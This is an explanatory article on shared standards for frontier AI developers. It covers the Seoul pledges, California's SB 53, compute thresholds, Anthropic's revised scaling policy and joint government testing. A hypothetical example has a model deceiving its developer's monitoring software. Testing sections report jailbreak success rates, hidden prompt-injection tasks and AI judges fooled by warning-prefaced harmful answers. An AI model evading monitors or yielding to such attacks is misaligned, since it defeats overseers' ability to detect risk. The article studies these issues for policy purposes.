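# Shared international standards for frontier AI developers and geopolitical competition

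## What a shared standard for frontier AI developers is

A shared standard for frontier AI developers is a requirement on testing, security, reporting or release that companies in more than one country accept, whether by pledge, code or law. Governments and companies have been trying to agree on such requirements since late 2023. They focus mostly on models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks, and on models that might act outside their developers' control. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the usual argument for joint rules, which is that frontier models cross borders in their development, use and effects, and no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. But American companies compete with one another, and the United States and its allies compete with China, so whenever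 a requirement is proposed, the parties have to consider who else will accept it.

### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. Models stop being frontier models as better ones appear. Sixteen companies used a similar definition in May 2024, when they signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) applies to general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models".

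Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can check for itself, ideally before it starts training. California set one in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer of such a model counts as a "large frontier developer" if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, and most of the law's duties fall on these developers.

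In December 2026 the leading frontier developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, on an index that combines the results of many tests into one score. The order was different that month in a ranking where people vote between anonymous answers. Google held the first three places, Meta (also American) the fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2 the seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology site's weekly report. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Kimi K3 from the Beijing company Moonshot, came 22nd, with models from Alibaba and Zhipu a few places behind.

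Several Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek, specialise in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the best open-weight model 12 points behind the leading model, up from a previous gap of 3. Part of that increase may come from a change to the index, which Artificial Analysis had just revised, moving most of it to private test questions. Either way, a standard that bound only the leading American developers would cover today's frontier but miss open-weight models some distance behind it. Once people have downloaded those models, no authority can recall every copy.

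### Four kinds of instrument

Companies favour pledges, which are public promises that nobody can enforce. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model proves too dangerous. If a company breaks its pledge, governments, journalists and customers can only embarrass it. At an earlier summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release. Six months later, three of them had not given the British testing institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

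Technical standards are narrower. They specify how to do a particular thing, such as running a test or securing a model's parameters, so that two organisations following the same document get comparable results. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it wants to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to mandate them. A technical standard binds a company only when a law, a contract or a large customer refers to it. SB 53 makes a weak reference of this kind, requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards without specifying how closely they must follow them.

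Companies can write technical standards too. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan for a standards body without government oversight. Such plans raise concerns about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to serve their own interests.

A government code is a set of practices that a public authority publishes and companies choose whether to sign up to. Its force depends on the law behind it, if there is one. The law firm Houthoff's guide, *AI Act*, explains that the European Union's code of practice of July 2025 is voluntary, but that signing it is a way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations. The United States has a voluntary framework without such obligations. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*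 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers can give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance, so a developer can decline without breaking any rule.

Only binding law gives officials the power to punish a developer. California's Attorney General can seek a civil penalty under SB 53, according to CalMatters' bill summary. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). The Commission can also demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the EU market, though it says it prefers to try technical talks first. Neither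 authority has power over a developer that does no business in its territory.

### What a complete standard has to settle

Whichever instrument they choose, the drafters of a complete standard have six things to settle:

1. which models it covers;
2. what developers must test;
3. who gets access to do the testing;
4. what result triggers action;
5. how developers report incidents;
6. what follows a breach.

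A hypothetical example shows how these fit together. Larkfield, a company with $2 billion in revenue, develops a model called Heron and operates in California. California's law is not itself a shared standard, but it is unusually detailed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind it, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks.

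SB 53 covers Larkfield's model Heron because its total training compute exceeds 10²⁶ operations. Larkfield uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the main training run and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and receives feedback. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but the law counts them together, for a total of 1.2 × 10²⁶.

Larkfield next runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The law concerns catastrophic risks, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must arise from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.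 Larkfield decides which tests to use. It picks one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, describes, in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. Suppose that 5 of 50 novices succeed alone and 20 of 50 succeed with Heron.

Larkfield largely decides whether anyone outside it sees this. It must describe its approach to using outside assessors and publish the extent of their involvement, but the law gives assessors no right of access. The European Commission has the power to request access to a model. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments should be required to test the most advanced models before release.

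Then Larkfield compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards, notify someone or stop. Its safety framework, written before the test, sets the threshold at a doubling of the novices' success rate. Heron quadrupled that rate. Larkfield adds filters that block questions about dangerous pathogens, runs the test again, finds that only 6 of 50 now succeed, and releases the model with a summary of the assessment. Another company could have set its threshold at a fivefold increase and released the same model without filters. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, but lets them choose the level. A shared standard could remove the difference between companies' thresholds, provided the signatories also agreed on how to run the test.

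A month after release, Larkfield discovers that Heron has been deceiving the company's monitoring software in ordinary use, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. This is a critical safety incident under the law, and Larkfield has 15 days to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. State officials may pass the report to the federal government. The law does not provide for sending it abroad, even if Heron has users in forty countries, and the public will see only anonymised annual totals. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls for common incident reporting protocols, which would address part of this gap.

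If Larkfield misses the deadline, the Attorney General can pursue the civil penalty. Under a mere pledge to report incidents, the company would face only bad publicity.

### Compute thresholds and capability thresholds

Heron met two kinds of threshold. The 10²⁶ figure is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Larkfield could work out from its training plans whether it would exceed this amount before spending anything. Checking the capability threshold required a finished model, 100 volunteers and a judgement about what their results meant. Compute thresholds are therefore useful for deciding who has to test, and capability thresholds for deciding what to do with the results.

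Counting operations is a flawed test because it measures effort, and developers keep getting more out of the same effort. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and warns that better algorithms may weaken the link over time. The warning has held up well. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A model can therefore be at the frontier in the ordinary sense but fall outside California's definition. McCandlish said that relying on the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left one incident, involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, outside the rules.

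Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June 2026. McCandlish conceded that this might bring in more of Anthropic's own models than of its rivals', since the company believes it trains more efficiently. The EU already uses 10²⁵ to identify models that may pose systemic risk. A lower threshold also covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the state's definition by 1 January 2027 and must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. At present they mostly cannot, because developers keep their training figures secret.

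Some developers are looking for a measure between the two. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Companies would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve, but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. The score also doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, so it would miss much of what a capability test is meant to find.

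### Why competition matters

Larkfield's testing and filters might take two months. A rival that skipped them could release first, win the customers and put the income into its next model. A developer or state that accepts a burden its rival avoids may fall behind, so each has a reason to wait for the others or promise less. A company risks losing its lead, which is how far ahead of another it is in model capability, measured in time. A state also risks losing strategic advantage, the military, economic or diplomatic power that comes from having better AI, or more of it, than its rivals. Governments protect a lead with export controls, which limit the supply of goods, software or services to foreigners. The United States has also withheld models from foreign users, while exempting trusted partners, the countries or organisations it allows to use them. Rivals can narrow a lead by distillation,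 which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Competition also limits openness, including about the information needed for outside checks. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers.

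### Main events, 2023 to 2026

The dates for June and July 2026 are those given by Tanner and colleagues.

- November 2023: 28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration, by the count in Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*.
- May 2024: sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments. Ten countries and the EU adopt a separate declaration, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces.
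- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit.
- July 2025: the EU publishes its code of practice, and China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 29 May 2026: digital ministers from the G7 (2026), a group of seven large advanced economies, endorse a revised framework for company reporting.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the order on voluntary access before release.
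- 15–17 June 2026: G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, France.
- By 1 July 2026: the United States restricts foreign access to Anthropic's latest models.
- 6–7 July 2026: the United Nations holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
- 17–20 July 2026: China hosts its annual AI conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries sign the agreement to set up its proposed organisation.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission gains its enforcement powers over developers of the most advanced models.
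- September 2026: news emerges of the American companies' planned standards body, which Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, compares to FINRA, the self-regulator of American stockbrokers.
- 10 November 2026: the Dutch government publishes the Paris Declaration.
- Early December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the signatories of the ten Dumfries House Principles, a new company pledge negotiated in Britain, according to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

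## The Seoul commitments: voluntary promises under competition

Of the sixteen companies that made the Seoul commitments in May 2024, nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu from China. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists four later signatories: the American companies Magic and Nvidia and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed. Moonshot is not among the twenty signatories either. The Paris Declaration of November 2026, also called the Paris Call, refers to the Seoul commitments.

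### What the companies promised

The text, which AGORA reproduces, contains eight commitments, most of them about a safety framework that each company promised to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In it, the company sets thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them and gives examples of what would cross them. The company also describes the safeguards that will keep its models below the thresholds. If no safeguards can do that, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

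This last promise is the strongest in the document, and it makes no exception for a company whose rivals continue. But the companies choose the thresholds, with input from their home governments only "as appropriate", and judge whether a model has crossed them, so a company can keep the promise by setting a threshold very high. A company may also withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. The text names no body to check compliance and no penalty for a breach. A company that changes its approach only has to publish the change and its reasons.

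### The G7's Hiroshima process

The G7 has a separate voluntary scheme, the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan started during its G7 presidency in 2023. The group agreed a code of conduct that asks organisations developing advanced AI to assess and reduce risks and to report on them publicly, but leaves the details to each developer. Under the Italian and Canadian presidencies of 2024 and 2025, the G7 added a reporting framework in which companies describe their practices in a common format. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, supports the framework.

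In May 2026 the G7 digital ministers commended a revised version of the framework and said they wanted more companies to take part. They noted "significantly broader private sector engagement" but did not say how many companies report. They also announced talks on making companies' risk assessments easier to compare, which suggests the common format has not yet achieved this. Their declaration mentions no outside check on companies' reports and no consequence for a company that stops reporting.

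### How many companies kept the promise

The simplest test of the Seoul pledge is whether a company has published a framework. When the deadline arrived in February 2025, most of the original sixteen signatories, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fulfilled every part of the promise, according to the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog (Journal of Cyber Policy, *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). By December 2025, METR counted twelve frameworks from the twenty signatories. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected every public version in September 2026, when the number was still twelve.

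METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that have published no safety policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The six include all three Chinese signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also makes this point, but notes that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies. IBM has summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR counts neither among the twelve companies with published policies.

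A company can also publish a framework that leaves out the central promise. The Seoul text covers halting both development and deployment, but METR found that only six companies' frameworks included conditions for both.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk-management organisation, examined the frameworks' contents in more detail. They derived 65 weighted criteria from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The table combines their overall scores with METR's findings and describes the frameworks as of late 2025.

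| Company | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Conditions for halting deployment (METR) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | Yes | No |
| xAI | 16% | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | 16% | No | Yes |
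| Magic | 11% | No | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | Yes | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No | No |

The median score was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational because aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop their practices. Even so, a company that copied the best existing clause on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from one another.

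Several of the gaps relate directly to the Seoul promise. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, usually because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" that an outsider cannot measure. Most used language that left pausing to their own discretion. The median score for safeguards against losing control of a model was 6 percent. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

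These scores measure documents, and a company's conduct may be better or worse. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the usual summary of test results, although it had committed to sharing such results in its framework. Conduct is harder to study because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, there are no standardised external audits. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third.

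Some evidence comes from earlier pledges, which companies began making to the White House in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gives the highest scores, all at least 66 percent, to the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments. The guidance may have helped, but companies that join a safety association may already have been more willing to comply.

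### How the frameworks have changed

Since the Seoul text allows companies to revise their approach if they explain the changes, Zhu examined how well they explain them. The study compares twelve pairs of successive versions of these approaches from seven companies. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and judged whether it had become stronger or weaker. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of the change.

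Of 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75 percent) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments. When companies published an account of their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and they did not mention 30 percent even as part of a general category. They were more likely to omit a weakening than a strengthening. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It later replaced this with faster progress than "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions, which is hard to reconcile with its Seoul promises.

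Zhu used Claude, made by one of the companies under study, for the first round of coding and for all the repeat checks. No second person coded the changes independently. The repeat checks were mostly consistent on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less consistent on whether the company had announced the change clearly, so the 75 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent one.

### Exceptions for rivals

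Some clauses let companies relax their safeguards because of what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors. Version 2.0 had no such provision. Meta's threshold applied only to a model that "would uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that matched a rival's dangerous abilities might not reach it. Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

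A reasonable argument for these clauses is that a careful company's safeguards prevent less harm when a careless company already offers the same capability. Stelling and colleagues note the Frontier Model Forum's warning that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards.

The argument becomes a problem when several companies use it. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from the previous section, has such a clause, and a rival releases a model as capable as Heron without filters on dangerous biology. Larkfield could remove Heron's filters, arguing that anyone Heron refuses will use the rival's model instead. A third company could then point to two unfiltered models and do the same. Each company after the first can claim to have added little risk, but all three models are now unfiltered. The Seoul text doesn't clearly rule this out, because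 it lets companies define thresholds by any "relevant risk factors", and a company could count its rivals' models as one.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. It linked capability levels to sets of safeguards. If the company's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The commitment covered both development and deployment and remained in later versions up to 2.2, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. By version 2.2, the policy also contained the clause about competitors, which made an exception to the promise.

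On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". A commitment to delay survives in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress into one:

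- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained the risk. It will then delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good.

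If one capable rival is close behind and careless, neither situation applies, and Anthropic has promised no delay. This is also when a pause would probably hurt the company most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the appendix containing these commitments. The company has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to its version history, and in November 2026 it chose to delay training its next model.

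The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors to justify going ahead, it must publish its analysis of them, and its board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers the most capable models and the public version omits important information. These duties give outsiders more to examine, but none requires the company to stop.

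Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on every developer. It argued that if careful companies paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Its announcement also gave other reasons (Anthropic, 2026). Tests had not clearly shown whether its models had crossed the thresholds. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for more capable models, such as security against the most capable state hackers. That last difficulty would exist even without competitors, and under the old policy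 it would have been a reason to stop.

Critics replied that the company had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers hold this view, and that some now consider all such promises by AI companies worthless. The critics ask why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. The objection is serious, because a promise to pause is useful mainly when competition gives a company reason not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because it expected that situation. The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy, which has no exception for when rivals are careless.

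Anthropic explained its reasons publicly and at length, as the Seoul text requires, but its account did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes that Zhu counted in this revision. Fifty-six of the changes weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and the rest were additions.

The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw an unenforced promise before it has to keep it, but weaker evidence about whether such promises change behaviour while they last. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop better filters against chemical and biological weapons, and that it put the associated safeguards into effect in May 2025 at reasonable cost, but outsiders cannot know whether it would have done so without the policy.

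It is also unclear whether a law like California's SB 53 would have preserved the commitment. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made the change, but the company uses a separate document to comply with it. According to Stelling and colleagues, the law allows fines of up to $1 million for a developer that violates its own framework. But Zhu explains that a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. To prevent a company from withdrawing a commitment to pause, a law would have to make that commitment mandatory.

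## The network of government testing institutes

A capability threshold is of little use if two competent testers can put the same model on opposite sides of it. Since 2024 a group of governments has worked on this problem through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has no authority over companies, and its members are the public bodies that test AI models or oversee such testing. They promised to cooperate in a statement of intent at the Seoul summit, on the same day that companies made their commitments there. They met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 to launch the network, according to its *Mission statement* (2024). The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership was the same in July 2026.

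### From safety to measurement

In June 2025 the American government renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its mission, but kept it within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) criticizes "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. It directs CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards.

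Six months later, after a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its own name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name also fits American policy better, which probably made it easier for CAISI to stay.

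China has never been a member of the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that one of CAISI's aims in the network is to "counter authoritarian influence", so the United States would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese institute. The network publishes its methods, so Chinese testers can use them but have no say in writing them.

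### One model, three scores

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They wanted to compare their methods, so they tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks that they knew were too easy for it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports how much the scores differed.

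One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. The model scored 96.4 percent in the American test and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the difference to different limits on the length of the model's output and different methods of extracting the final answer from the text.

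For example, suppose the model must work out how many pencils there are in 12 boxes of 8. It can lose credit for reasons unrelated to its arithmetic. If the limit cuts it off mid-reasoning, it never reaches 96 and gets no credit. If it writes "That makes 96 pencils in 12 boxes", a program that takes the last number in the text records 12 and marks the answer wrong.

After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, well within the American margin of error of 0.5 points. The British score was 94.8, with a margin of 0.6. If a standard had required safeguards at 95 percent, the original American result would have triggered them, but the original Singaporean result would not have. Even after the corrections, the British result would have been too close to the threshold to determine whether safeguards were required.

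On another benchmark, SQuAD2.0, the scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The model had to answer questions about a passage, including some that the passage didn't answer. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. It scored 77.5 with Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, and 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions alone. The American figure is a better guide to what the model can do with skilled help, and the British one to what a casual user might get, so a standard has to specify which of these to measure.

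### Translation and graders

The second exercise took place in the months before February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that every member except the United States took part. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts covering violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

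Human reviewers judged 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though on privacy they did worse in English than in some other languages. Jailbreaking produced the largest differences. In separate tests by the Japanese institute, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English, compared with 33 and 23 percent for the other model. A developer that tested only in English would have missed much of this weakness.

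The institutes also compared human reviewers with an AI judge, a third model that graded the answers. On one set of 400 Japanese answers, the judge rejected 41. The human reviewers rejected the same 41 and another 40, so the tested model scored about 90 percent with the judge and 80 percent with the reviewers. Across all the tests, human and AI verdicts differed in 18.9 percent of Japanese cases and in more than 5 percent of cases in six of the ten languages. In the most common type of disagreement, the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer because of the warning. The reviewers could see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which may have influenced their own.

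Translation caused subtler problems. The Canadian institute translated the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong readers but judged the answers by Canadian law and culture. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. The request was harmless there, so a helpful answer did not show that a safeguard was weak.

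### Agents and their tools

In July 2025 the network published its third exercise at a meeting in Vancouver. The exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter to carry out multi-step tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as in the second exercise, again without the United States.

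Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Malay and Cantonese were dropped and Hindi was added. An agent passed if it refused a malicious request, ignored malicious instructions hidden in a file or web page, or did a harmless task safely. The two unnamed models passed about 46 and 23 percent of the tasks on average. These figures do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't complete one. Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the judge and the language.

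Some agents also seemed safe because they were incompetent. Both models resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers suspected that the models couldn't follow the Farsi instructions, because the models had also failed to use many of the translated tools. The reviewers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

Britain led the other part, on cybersecurity. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran these tests, and the third was Australia. They gave two more unnamed models 119 hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench, and varied the settings one at a time:

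- **Prompts:** Instructions to reason in a structured way lowered one model's score on Intercode from 67.5 to 62 percent. Across all the tests, however, changing the prompt had no significant effect.
- **Tools:** Removing one tool had no significant effect on success either, because the agents found ways around it, such as running Python code from the command line. They used far more computation in doing so.
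- **Temperature:** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average Intercode score by about 39 percent but hardly affected the other's.
- **Length limit:** Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), solved almost no additional puzzles.

Faults in the test environment may have lowered the scores as well. One task required the agent to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and 4 of 10 attempts failed as a direct result. A keyword search found signs of faulty infrastructure in 40 percent of one model's failures and 13 percent of the other's.

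Some members have continued testing in smaller groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a joint exercise with South Korea that tested whether agents can do everyday office tasks without leaking data.

### What testers must fix in advance

In July 2026 the network completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It applies to tests that a computer grades. For two institutes to get comparable results, they need to settle the following before they start:

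- the exact version of the model, the service that runs it and whether its safeguards are on;
- the questions, the prompts and any worked examples;
- the temperature, the length limit, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts at each question;
- the scoring rules, the grader and how to extract an answer from the text.

The guidance is strictest about scoring, which should always be the same. Prompts may differ if the aim is to find the best each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. But testers who refine prompts should do so on one set of questions and report the score on another. They should also check AI judges against human reviewers and keep full logs, which is how the American and Singaporean teams traced their disagreement.

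The guidance is voluntary, and for most settings it asks testers to record and justify their choice without prescribing one. Two institutes could therefore both comply and still get different scores, though a reader could see why. The guidance doesn't cover agents, tests of safeguards, or studies of whether a model helps people do something they otherwise couldn't, such as Larkfield's novice experiment with Heron. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Paris Call of November 2026 gives the network a further task, which a later section covers.

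### Testing before release

The joint exercises did not give members access to unreleased models, which requires an agreement with the developer. Britain relied at first on the Bletchley promises, which developers were slow to keep. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, counts eight developers that made these promises, while Politico counted four. The American institute reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Britain and the United States have agreed to share information and develop tests together, and Canada's institute has a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

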